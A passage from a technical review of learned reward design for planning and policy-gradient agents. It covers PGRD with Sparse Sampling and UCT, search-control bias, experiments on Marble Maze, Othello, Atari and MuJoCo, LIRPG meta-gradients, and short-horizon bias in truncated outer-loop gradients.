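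Designers rarely have exact leaf values. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (2021) reports tests on a simulated car whose controller plans five steps ahead to minimise a cost, which is equivalent to maximising a reward. The true cost covers collisions, leaving the road, driving on lane lines and driving too slowly. When the controller was given a different cost, found by evolutionary search, the car changed lanes when it should have, and the true cost fell by 86 per cent in one scenario. A redesigned cost could still improve a controller that already had a learned value at its horizon. *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (2025) applies the same kind of cost design to controlling simulated bodies with muscles.

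### Errors inside the search tree

Full search becomes impractical when each action has many possible outcomes. *Sparse Sampling*, an algorithm that Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 1999, draws only $C$ outcomes from the model for each action at each state in the tree. The computation required no longer depends on how many states the environment has, but it still grows exponentially with depth. With four actions and two samples per action, a three-step tree has 512 leaves.

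Sampling makes every score in the tree noisy, and taking the maximum of noisy scores biases the result upward. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the estimate for each is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The larger estimate is $+1$ three times in four, so on average the planner values the state at 0.5 instead of 0. This happens at every level, so the error compounds in deeper trees. An exact leaf value does not prevent it, because the leaf value covers the part of the tree beyond the search horizon, and the errors arise in the part the planner has searched.

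*UCT*, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006, avoids the exponential cost. It simulates $N$ paths from the current state, one after another, and concentrates on actions that have done well so far. At a state $s$ that lies $d$ steps into the simulation, it tries the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a,d)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s,d)}{n(s,a,d)}}$$

Here $Q$ is the average return of the earlier paths that took action $a$ at this point, and $n$ is the number of visits. The second term, weighted by $c$, favours actions that UCT has seldom tried. This term affects only the search, so it is not part of the agent's reward.

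Early paths include many poor actions, and the returns from those paths stay in the averages. Sorg and colleagues call the resulting error *search-control bias*. It usually lowers the estimates, whereas taking the maximum in Sparse Sampling raises them. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) also describes this contrast.

A small example shows why a leaf value may not help. An agent can go left or right and then takes one more action, which always returns it to the start. After going left, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. After going right, both actions earn 0.6. Going left is better because the agent can then earn 1. But if the planner has so far tried the two actions on the left equally often, it scores left at 0.5 and right at 0.6. A learned reward of 0.2 for entering the left cell raises the left score to 0.7 and corrects the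 choice. A leaf value cannot do this, because every path ends at the start and so gets the same leaf value.

### The gradient through a sampled tree

To learn such rewards, Sorg and colleagues extended PGRD to both planners. As with full search, this requires the derivative of the scores at the root with respect to the reward weights $\eta$.

In Sparse Sampling, the tree itself is random. Averaging over all possible trees would be far too expensive, but it is also unnecessary. The planner samples outcomes from its model without consulting the reward, so it could draw the whole tree $T$ first and fill in the rewards afterwards. The probability of drawing $T$ and then taking action $a$ is $p(T|s)\,\pi_\eta(a|T)$, and $\eta$ appears only in the second factor. Hence

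$$\nabla_\eta\log\big[p(T|s)\,\pi_\eta(a|T)\big]=\nabla_\eta\log\pi_\eta(a|T)$$

The agent can therefore treat the tree as part of its internal state and differentiate the scores on the tree it happened to draw:

$$\nabla_\eta Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\Big[\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s,a,s'_j)+\gamma\,\nabla_\eta Q(s'_j,b^*_j)\Big]$$

where $s'_j$ is the $j$-th sampled outcome and $b^*_j$ is the best-scoring action there. This is the earlier recursion, with an average over samples in place of the average over all outcomes. The random trees make the gradient noisier, but the method, PGRD-SS, keeps PGRD's convergence guarantee under the same assumptions.

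UCT cannot draw its tree first, because the rewards along early paths determine which actions it tries later. A small change in $\eta$ may send the next simulated path elsewhere and alter every path after it. PGRD-UCT ignores this dependence and differentiates the scores as if the simulated paths were fixed:

$$\nabla_\eta Q(s_0,a)=\frac{1}{n(a)}\sum_{i:\,a_0^i=a}\;\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_k^i,a_k^i,s_{k+1}^i)$$

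The outer sum covers the $n(a)$ paths that began with action $a$. UCT can add up these gradients while it adds up the returns.

Sorg and colleagues justify the shortcut by UCT's convergence. With unlimited paths, UCT's scores approach those of full search, and the order in which it tried the actions stops mattering. Shah (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the original convergence proof incomplete and proved convergence for a version whose exploration bonus is polynomial instead of logarithmic. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites a later extension to environments with random outcomes. Even a repaired proof offers PGRD-UCT limited support, because search-control bias vanishes in the same limit as the dependence that the shortcut ignores, which leaves the learned reward no such bias to correct. The experiments use 100 paths per decision,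 so the case for the shortcut rests on their results.

### Marble Maze

Marble Maze is a five-by-five grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal earns an objective reward of 1 and sends the agent back to the start, while falling into a pit sends it back without a reward. Each trial used a new maze drawn at random from all solvable ones. A single fall can ruin the return of a simulated path, so the mazes produce noisy scores and strong search-control bias.

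The learned reward was a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and next state. Sorg and colleagues compared it with three kinds of leaf value:

- a table with one entry per state, which PGRD tuned in the form of a shaped reward;
- values that SARSA, a standard value-learning algorithm, estimated from the objective reward;
- the exact optimal values, which the researchers could compute because the mazes are small.

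In the Sparse Sampling experiment, one move in five slipped sideways and the planner sampled two outcomes per action. Over 100 trials at each setting, the learned rewards outperformed the leaf values at every horizon from 1 to 4 and came close to optimal behaviour. Agents using only the objective reward did better when they searched deeper, but with exact leaf values, the agent with a horizon of 1 outperformed the one with a horizon of 3. The leaf values already accounted for future rewards, so the extra search added more noise than useful information.

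The UCT experiment removed the slipping so that random outcomes could not explain any difference, and averaged 50 trials at each horizon from 1 to 15. Deeper search again reduced the benefit of leaf values, and agents using them did better at a horizon of 5 than at 15. Learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour at every horizon. At a horizon of 5, leaf values tuned by PGRD also outperformed the exact ones, so the best leaf value for a bounded planner need not be the state's true value.

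The comparison has two weaknesses. In the Sparse Sampling experiment, PGRD's leaf values did worse than SARSA's, so PGRD had not found the best leaf values available. The reward table was also much larger than the leaf-value table, with enough entries to specify a good move in every cell, so some of its advantage may come from its size.

### Othello

Sorg's thesis removed the difference in size in experiments on the board game Othello. Each of the 64 squares has one learned weight, and a position's value is the total weight of the agent's squares minus that of its opponent's. One reward adds this value after every move, while the other adds only the change in value, which makes it potential-based and therefore equivalent to a leaf value. The agent played against a fixed UCT opponent that had the same horizon and used the objective reward. Both players simulated 100 paths per move.

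At a horizon of 2, the path-dependent reward had no advantage. At 16, it outperformed every leaf value in the comparison, including one learned from a million games of self-play. At 32, it was statistically indistinguishable from the best leaf value. Sorg suggests that 100 paths were too few at that horizon, and that the bias became too strong for either method to correct. He expected the advantage to return with more paths but did not test this. A learned reward therefore tolerates deeper search better than a leaf value does, but only up to a limit, which did not appear in the small mazes.

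### Atari with a neural network

In these experiments, a person supplied either a table or a short list of features. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016), Guo, Singh and colleagues instead learned the features from the screen. Their method, PGRD-DL, adds a bonus to the objective reward. The objective reward is the change in game score, reduced to $+1$ or $-1$. A convolutional neural network computes the bonus for each action from the last four screens. UCT plans with the sum of the two rewards and uses the game emulator as its model. The gradient passes from the action probabilities through UCT's average returns into the network, using the same shortcut as PGRD-UCT.

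The original PGRD update was so noisy here that the network's weights could diverge. Guo and colleagues therefore subtracted a *baseline* $b$, the running average of the objective reward, and collected the gradient over a whole episode before changing the weights:

$$g_{t+1}=g_t+(r^{\text{obj}}_{t+1}-b)\,z_{t+1}$$

The trace $z$ is the same as before. Without a baseline, any positive reward reinforces all the recent actions, even if the reward is lower than usual. Subtracting a constant from the reward does not change the average gradient, because the score function has mean zero. A well-chosen constant does reduce the gradient's noise.

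Guo and colleagues trained a separate bonus for each of 25 games, for up to 5,000 plays or a million steps, then froze it and measured the average score over 20 further plays. The bonus significantly improved UCT on 18 games and raised the score more than tenfold on four of them.

UCT takes about 300 milliseconds per decision with the bonus and 200 without it. Guo and colleagues therefore also gave plain UCT the extra time, either to look 200 frames ahead instead of 100 or to simulate 200 paths instead of 100. The table gives average scores for the four games with tenfold gains and for two games in which more search did better than the bonus.

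| Game | Plain UCT | UCT with learned bonus | UCT, double depth | UCT, double paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Demon Attack | 5,696 | 121,472 | 72,968 | 67,166 |
| Q\*bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 | 77,211 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 | 1,516 |

The bonus outperformed both larger searches on 15 of the 18 games it had improved. On the other ten of the 25 games, one of the larger searches had a higher average, though often by a small margin. In Breakout, the bonus multiplied the plain score by 15 but scored only 1.45 times as much as the deeper search. Of the four tenfold gains, only the one in Star Gunner remains tenfold against the larger searches. The comparison equalizes time per decision but doesn't count the thousands of training plays.

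The bonuses that Guo and colleagues inspected steer the agent away from delayed harm. In one Ms. Pac-Man position, the agent will meet an enemy if it keeps moving up. The bonus is negative for continuing up and positive for turning away, while the objective reward is zero for every action. In Q\*bert, the bonus penalises a step off the edge of the pyramid many frames before the game registers the lost life. A good estimate of the next state's value could steer the agent in the same way. Guo and colleagues did not test a learned leaf value, so their results show that a learned reward can be a better use of time than more search, but not that it is better than a leaf value on these games.

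Planners that learn a value and a policy have since replaced this kind of system. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) tested MuZero on 57 Atari games, where it set a new record by searching a learned model, with a learned policy to suggest actions and a learned value to evaluate each leaf. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, also combines a learned value and policy, and *Minibal* (2026) describes its search as a dominant template for games in which players can see the full position. The learned policy directly reduces search-control bias by steering early simulations away from poor actions. MuZero can also plan with a prediction of the objective reward itself.

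## Learning a reward for an agent that is itself learning

In PGRD, the planner is fixed, so a change in the reward changes the agent's behaviour at once. An agent that learns by the policy gradient chooses actions with a policy network and uses the reward only to update the network's parameters. Changing the learned reward during training therefore affects its behaviour only after further updates.

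The outer loop therefore has to differentiate through the agent's learning. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) does this with an algorithm called LIRPG, which trains the reward and the policy together in a single lifetime. After each policy update, LIRPG changes the reward in the direction that would have made that update increase the objective reward more.

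### The gradient through a policy update

In LIRPG, a neural network with parameters $\eta$ computes a learned reward $r_\eta(s,a)$. The agent trains on the sum $r^{\text{obj}}+\lambda r_\eta$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. After an episode, it takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on this sum:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\sum_t\big(G^{\text{obj}}_t+\lambda G^{\eta}_t\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

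Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $G^{\text{obj}}_t$ and $G^{\eta}_t$ are the discounted totals of the objective and learned rewards from action $a_t$ onwards.

The outer objective is $J^{\text{obj}}(\theta')$, the expected objective return of the updated policy. It depends on $\eta$ only through $\theta'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{obj}}(\theta')=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{obj}}(\theta')$$

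The last factor is the usual policy gradient, taken at the new parameters. The other factor describes how the update would have differed with a slightly different learned reward. Zheng and colleagues treat the old parameters $\theta$ as a constant, and the objective rewards do not depend on $\eta$. Only the term with $G^{\eta}_t$ is left:

$$\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\eta}=\alpha\lambda\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_k,a_k)\Big)^{\!\top}$$

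Multiplying the two factors together gives a form that is easier to interpret:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{obj}}(\theta')=\alpha\lambda\sum_t c_t\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_k,a_k),\qquad c_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\cdot\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{obj}}(\theta')$$

Each $c_t$ is a single number, which is positive if making $a_t$ more probable would increase the updated policy's objective return. LIRPG raises the learned rewards for $a_t$ and the actions that followed it when $c_t$ is positive, and lowers them when it is negative. The reward parameters move a step of size $\beta$ along the total, the agent keeps $\theta'$ as its new policy, and the next episode begins.

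Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) developed the same idea at about the same time in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, for any differentiable update $\theta'=\theta+f(\tau,\theta,\eta)$, where $\tau$ is a stretch of experience. They used it to learn the discount factor and a parameter that controls how much the agent relies on its own value estimates. Their method can keep a fading record of how earlier updates depended on $\eta$. Without that record, it considers only the latest update, as LIRPG does, and they call this version a greedy meta-gradient.

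If an agent also learns a value function, its estimates of future reward go out of date whenever $\eta$, and therefore the reward, changes during training. Xu and colleagues handle this by giving the current $\eta$ to the policy and value networks as an extra input. This is easy when $\eta$ is two numbers but harder when it is all the weights of a reward network. *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* (Zhang, Stadie and Ba, 2020) passes only the weights of the reward network's last layer to the policy.

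### Scoring the new policy on the old episode

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{obj}}(\theta')$ describes the updated policy, but the agent has so far acted only with the old one. Collecting a new episode for every reward update would double the experience needed. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the old episode and correct for the mismatch by *importance sampling*, which weights each action by how much more or less often the new policy would take it:

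$$\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{obj}}(\theta')\approx\sum_t \rho_t\,G^{\text{obj}}_t\,\nabla_{\theta'}\log\pi_{\theta'}(a_t|s_t)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of taking $a_t$ divided by the old policy's. Multiplying the score function by $\rho_t$ gives the gradient of the new probability, divided by the old probability.

This corrects only for the choice of $a_t$. The old policy also chose the actions that led to $s_t$ and the later actions that contributed to $G^{\text{obj}}_t$, so the approximation is good only while the two policies stay close. In the paper's published reviews (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer asked whether the importance weights could make the gradient too large. They can, because an action that had probability 0.01 under the old policy has its term multiplied by 100. The implementation limits this by capping the gradient's norm.

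Reusing the episode also lets chance affect both the update and its evaluation. If an action happened to precede a high score, the update makes that action more probable, and the same high score then counts as evidence that the update was good. In Xu and colleagues' formulation, the agent updates on one sample of experience and the outer loop scores the result on a later, independent sample. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a one-step meta-gradient to tune a coefficient in the policy's loss and likewise scores the updated policy on a separate batch of data.

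### An example with two levers

In a simple example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. The left lever earns an objective reward of 1 and the right lever earns 0. The probability of choosing left is $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $\theta$ starts at 0, so the agent initially chooses each lever half the time. The learned reward adds a bonus $\eta$ for the left lever. Both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 1, and the example uses exact expectations instead of samples.

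The agent's expected training reward is $(1+\eta)\,\sigma(\theta)$. The slope of $\sigma$ at 0 is 0.25, so the policy update gives

$$\theta'=0.25\,(1+\eta)$$

With no bonus, $\theta'$ is 0.25, and the probability of choosing left rises from 0.5 to about 0.562. The outer objective is the expected objective reward after the update, which is $\sigma(\theta')$. Its derivative with respect to the bonus is

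$$\frac{d\,\sigma(\theta')}{d\eta}=\sigma'(0.25)\times0.25\approx0.2461\times0.25\approx0.0615$$

The derivative is positive, so LIRPG increases the bonus. If $\beta$ is also 1, the bonus becomes 0.0615. The next policy update then moves $\theta$ from 0.25 to about 0.511, compared with 0.496 without the bonus, and the probability of choosing left becomes 0.625 instead of 0.622.

Importance sampling recovers the exact slope here. The old policy chose left half the time, and each of those choices contributes $0.2461/0.5\approx0.492$ to the estimate. Choosing right contributes nothing because it earns no objective reward, so the average is 0.2461. The estimate is exact because the example has only one decision, so no earlier or later actions need correcting.

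### Reward scale and step size

The bonus in this example only makes the agent take larger steps. An agent trained on the objective reward alone, with a step size of $1+\eta$, would make the same update. The derivative is positive for every value of $\theta$, so LIRPG keeps increasing the bonus throughout training. The final bonus therefore depends on how long training lasted and is a poor measure of how good the left lever is. Because the agent improves faster, someone who looked only at its scores might conclude that the outer loop had discovered a better reward.

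The same can happen in any task. If the learned reward is $c$ times the objective reward, the sum is $(1+\lambda c)\,r^{\text{obj}}$, and a plain policy-gradient step on it is $1+\lambda c$ times as long. Scaling the reward therefore has the same effect as changing the step size, so a rising score does not by itself show that the learned reward contains any information about the task.

This dependence also appears in other settings. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the appropriate step size depends on the size of the rewards, and rescales the rewards to between $-1$ and 1. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) divides each update by the spread of recent rewards, and says a tuned step-size schedule could probably have the same effect.

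Many modern agents use optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp, which divide each step by a running measure of the gradient's size. According to *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these optimisers are scale-invariant, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant should have much less effect on the length of the step. But the scale can matter in other ways. For example, the Atari agent in the LIRPG experiments also receives a small incentive to keep its policy random. If all the rewards became ten times larger, that incentive would be ten times weaker relative to them, and the agent would explore less.

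*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged and can make sampled updates noisier. The shaping terms added to the return after $a_t$ cancel to leave $-\Phi(s_t)$, which is the same for every action in that state and so acts only as a baseline. A learned reward that changes the expected update must therefore do something other than potential-based shaping. It may rescale the objective reward, as in the lever example, or change the agent's preferences without the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

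A learned reward can also carry real information about the task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a thesis, derives the meta-gradient for a simple learner that has a separate parameter for every action in every state and updates its policy from immediate rewards only:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\mu(s,a)\,A^{\text{obj}}(s,a)\,\nabla_\eta\Big(r_\eta(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b|s)\,r_\eta(s,b)\Big)\Big]$$

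Here $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the *advantage* $A^{\text{obj}}(s,a)$ is how much the expected objective return after that action exceeds the policy's average in that state. The outer loop raises the learned reward for actions with a positive advantage, relative to the alternatives in the same state. If an action earns its objective reward twenty steps later, the learned reward can credit the action immediately. An agent that trains on full returns would eventually learn the same thing, but those returns also include the effects of the nineteen actions in between, which take many episodes to average out.

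### Atari games

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient agent that compares each return with the estimate of a learned value network. They added two networks, one to produce the learned reward and one to estimate the objective return. The reward network took the last four screens as input and gave each action a reward between $-1$ and 1. The objective reward was the change in game score, limited to the same range. They ran each agent five times per game, for 50 million steps each time.

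LIRPG scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10 per cent on nine of them. The final version of the paper also compares LIRPG with two simple bonuses. The *live bonus* gives the agent a constant reward for every step it survives, and the *count-based bonus* gives it more reward for screens it has rarely seen. The table summarises the gains per game, which Zheng and colleagues normalise by human scores.

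| LIRPG compared with | Median gain | Games with a gain of 10% or more | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 14% | 9 | 2% (Double Dunk) | 189% (Up'n Down) |
| A2C with live bonus | 6% | 4 | −11% (Space Invaders) | 179% (Up'n Down) |
| A2C with count-based bonus | 7% | 6 | 0% (Atlantis) | 62% (Up'n Down) |

The live bonus, a constant reward for staying alive, accounts for much of the difference. In Asterix, LIRPG outperformed plain A2C by 44 per cent but did 7 per cent worse than A2C with the live bonus, so the bonus helped more in that game than a trained reward network.

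The comparison with plain A2C also favours LIRPG because its settings were tuned for each game. The researchers tried six values of $\lambda$ and four values of another weight, and plotted the best result, while the A2C baseline kept its default settings. For the live bonus, they tried only four values on two games and used the best one for all 15. Choosing the best of many noisy results produces an apparent gain even if the method does nothing. Suppose LIRPG had no effect, the researchers tried all 24 combinations, and every result was an independent draw from the same distribution. The best of the 24 would then outperform the single baseline 24 times out of 25, and would do so on all 15 games with a probability of about 0.54. Beating the baseline on every game is therefore weak evidence that LIRPG helps. Selection could explain the gains of 2 to 5 per cent on five games, but it is a much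 less plausible explanation for a gain of 189 per cent.

According to the paper, the researchers picked games on which A2C was known to perform well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. That is a reasonable way to look for an effect, but the average gain on these games is probably larger than it would be across all Atari games.

Zheng and colleagues also inspected the learned rewards. For each game, they froze the reward and policy networks from a good run and recorded another 100,000 steps. The reward for most actions varied considerably during play, so the reward network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The agent chose actions with higher average rewards more often, but this would be true of any reward it had trained on.

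Simple rescaling is unlikely to explain the largest gains. The highest value of $\lambda$ was 0.05, so a learned reward that copied the objective reward could have increased the step by at most 5 per cent. However, the reward network gives a reward at every step, while points in a game are often rare. With the agents' discount of 0.99, the maximum learned reward over 100 steps adds up to about 3.2, more than the reward for scoring a point. The learned reward could therefore have strongly influenced training, either by giving useful credit for good actions or simply by acting as a bonus for staying alive. A baseline with a tuned step size and randomness incentive would have helped to separate these explanations.

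Learning a few settings that stay the same in every state can also bring large gains. Xu and colleagues used meta-gradients to adjust the discount factor and the value-estimate setting of a stronger agent than A2C, and set what was then a record across 57 Atari games. In preliminary experiments, letting these settings vary from state to state brought no significant benefit.

### Robot tasks with delayed rewards

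The other experiments used robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. These tasks normally reward the agent at every step. To make them harder, Zheng and colleagues gave the objective reward only every 10, 20 or 40 steps, as an accumulated total. The agent still received the learned reward at every step.

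With a delay of 20, LIRPG significantly improved PPO on four of the five tasks and made it worse on Ant, averaged over ten runs of a million steps. It also outperformed a live bonus on four tasks and roughly matched it on HalfCheetah. This comparison is fairer than the one on Atari, because LIRPG used the same settings on all five tasks while the researchers tuned the live bonus separately for each. They don't explain the failure on Ant, which a reviewer also pointed out.

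They then trained the policy on the learned reward alone, so that the objective reward influenced the agent only through the outer loop. Compared with training on the sum of both rewards, this performed similarly on three tasks, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. This is the best evidence in the paper that the reward network learns something about the task. A live bonus on its own would give the agent no reason to move forward, and rescaling cannot explain the result because the inner loop has no objective reward to rescale. In the lever example, the policy update would be $\theta'=0.25\,\eta$, so the policy would not change until the outer loop had raised the bonus. The agent could then learn which lever was better only from the bonus.

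The similarity between the two versions is less surprising given how Zheng and colleagues combined the rewards. On the robot tasks they set $\lambda$ to 1 and multiplied the objective reward by 0.01, so an objective reward averaging 2 per step added only 0.02 to the sum, while the learned reward could add up to 1. The agent that trained on both may already have been learning mostly from the learned reward. The experiment also doesn't show that the final learned reward could train a new agent, because the outer loop kept adjusting it to suit the current policy throughout training.

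Zhang and colleagues later tested LIRPG on standard MuJoCo tasks without the reward delay, using the original LIRPG code and five runs per task. It did not improve PPO's final performance and was sometimes unstable. Although they were promoting a competing method, their result is compatible with the earlier one. When the objective reward arrives at every step, the learned reward has less to add, and the agent still has to learn from a training reward that keeps changing. Their own method outperformed PPO on every task they tried. It penalises differences between the total learned reward and the total objective reward over a stretch of experience. This keeps the two on roughly the same scale, so the gain is less likely to be explained by a change of step size. But the method also changes the structure of the policy network, so the gain may not come from the learned reward alone.

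### Rare rewards and delayed benefits

Zhang and colleagues also argue that artificially delaying rewards does not reproduce a task where rewards are truly rare. An agent in a delayed task still receives a reward every 20 steps whatever it does, so it can compare a good stretch with a bad one. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, an agent may go thousands of episodes without one. Every $G^{\text{obj}}_t$ in the outer gradient is then zero, so LIRPG, like PGRD, cannot improve the learned reward.

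The meta-gradient provides no learning signal until the agent succeeds at least once, so two methods use another source of exploration. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent visits a region more often. This leads the agent to explore until it finds some objective reward, which the learned reward can then build on. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) instead trains several exploratory policies on different intrinsic rewards. When these policies find objective reward, the algorithm passes the resulting gradients back through their updates to improve a shared base policy.

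LIRPG has a related problem with benefits that take many updates to appear. Suppose an agent learns to pick up a key but needs a hundred more updates to learn to open a door with it. Until then, picking up the key wastes time and slightly lowers the objective return. LIRPG evaluates the learned reward by the next policy, so it lowers the reward for picking up the key, even though a higher one would have increased the return later. Gupta and colleagues point out more generally that differentiating through one or a few updates cannot fully capture the result of training to the end. Differentiating through more updates has its own problems. *One Step at a Time* (2021) compares meta-gradients through one and several updates, and *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that estimating the agent's updates from samples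 biases the meta-gradient. Zheng and colleagues (2019) used many lifetimes instead of one and trained the reward on the return of each whole lifetime.

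## How the outer gradient is estimated and what the shortcuts cost

LIRPG judges a learned reward by a single policy update, but a designer usually cares about a whole lifetime, which may contain hundreds of thousands of updates. In principle, the outer loop can differentiate through all of them. Let each update be $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\alpha\,g_\eta(\theta_k)$, where $g_\eta$ is the policy gradient on the learned reward. The effect of the reward parameters on the agent, $D_k=\partial\theta_k/\partial\eta$, then follows

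$$D_{k+1}=\Big(I+\alpha\frac{\partial g_\eta}{\partial\theta_k}\Big)D_k+\alpha\frac{\partial g_\eta}{\partial\eta}$$

The last term is the direct effect of the reward on the newest update, and LIRPG uses only this term. The first term carries forward the effects of earlier updates and contains the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the agent's training objective.

Standard software computes this by working backwards from the end of the lifetime, so it has to store the agent's parameters at every update. For an agent with a million parameters and 100,000 updates, that takes about 400 gigabytes. Carrying $D_k$ forwards avoids this storage, but $D_k$ has a column for every reward parameter, so the method is practical only when there are few reward parameters. The gradient can also be too erratic to use. If each update amplifies earlier effects by 1 per cent, a thousand updates amplify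 them about 21,000-fold.

The table compares the main alternatives.

| Method | What it computes | Memory | Experience | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Gradient through the latest $N$ updates | Grows with $N$ | $N$ updates per estimate | Ignores later effects |
| Truncation with a learned value | The same, plus a predicted return for the rest of the lifetime | Grows with $N$ | Also needs lifetimes to train the prediction | Wrong predictions |
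| Implicit differentiation | How the fully trained agent changes with the reward | No training history, but needs the Hessian | Near-complete training before each reward update | Assumes the agent has converged |
| Penalty method | Difference between two fully trained agents | No history or Hessian | Near-complete training of both agents | Bias or noise, depending on the penalty |
| Evolution strategies | Average effect of random changes to the reward | One agent at a time | Many lifetimes, more for larger reward networks | Noise |
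| Black-box reinforcement learning | Policy gradient for a second agent whose actions are rewards | A record of experience, but no inner updates | Many lifetimes | Noise |

### Truncation and short-horizon bias

Even a noise-free truncated gradient can favour the wrong reward. Suppose an agent can eat a berry, worth an objective reward of 0.3, or pick up a key. With the key, it can open a door, worth 1, or walk away, worth 0. It takes the key with probability $p$ and then opens the door with probability $q$, so its expected objective return is $0.3(1-p)+pq$. It starts with $p=0.5$ and $q=0$ and adjusts both by exact gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01, keeping them between 0 and 1.

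The designer compares two learned rewards, and the agent trains on the learned reward alone. The berry reward is 1 for eating the berry. The key reward is 1 for taking the key and another 1 for opening the door.

| Updates | Objective return with the berry reward | Objective return with the key reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.1496 |
| 38 | 0.264 | 0.268 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.883 |

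After one update with the key reward, the agent is slightly worse because it gives up berries for a key it cannot yet use. An outer loop that evaluates the agent after one update therefore selects the berry reward. It would select the berry reward again before every later update, since an agent that trains on berries never learns to open the door. The key reward scores higher only if the outer loop evaluates the agent after at least 38 updates.

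*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) named this error and analysed it for step sizes in ordinary neural-network training. It models the loss as a noisy valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. A smaller step reduces the bouncing between the sides, which lowers the loss at once, but it also slows progress along the floor. Optimizing over a short horizon therefore favours steps that are too small. In experiments on standard image datasets, meta-optimization chose step sizes that were too small by several orders of magnitude, even with a horizon of 100 updates. The scale of a learned reward can act as a step size, so the same bias could make an outer loop shrink the reward too early.

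The size of the bias depends on the problem. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports tests on training runs shortened enough to make full differentiation feasible. Differentiating through the full run gave much better final results on small regression datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

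One remedy is to add an estimate of what happens after the truncated window. Zheng and colleagues did this when training rewards over whole lifetimes, with a learned value function that predicts the return remaining in the agent's lifetime. In the key example, the function would have to predict a higher return for an agent that is slightly more likely to take the key. The outer loop can learn this only if some agents go on to open the door within their lifetimes.

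### Longer windows and noisier gradients

Looking further ahead reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier. *One Step at a Time* measured both effects on the video game Snake. The outer loop adjusted four settings of an A2C agent, including the discount factor. Before each real update, it simulated the next $n$ updates on fresh experience, differentiated through them, and kept only the first. The table gives averages over three runs, with noise relative to looking one update ahead.

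| Updates ahead | Final return | Noise in the meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| 1 to 3, averaged | 115 | 1.7 |
| 1 to 5, averaged | 113 | 2.6 |

In a small prediction problem, averaging 256 gradient estimates at every step removed most of the noise, and looking further ahead then helped. This suggests that noise caused the decline beyond three updates in Snake. The methods in the last two rows combine the gradients for all the shorter horizons, giving more weight to the nearest. This keeps much of the benefit with far less noise. Three runs are too few to show a real difference between 113 and 115.

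Many estimators also leave out part of the gradient. A learned reward changes the agent's early policies, and those policies determine the experience from which the agent learns next. If $R$ is the return of a final episode $h$, and $\mathcal{D}_j$ is the batch of experience for update $j$, then the full gradient for $K$ updates is

$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\Big(D_K^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_K}\log p(h;\theta_K)+\sum_{j<K}D_j^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_j}\log p(\mathcal{D}_j;\theta_j)\Big)\Big]$$

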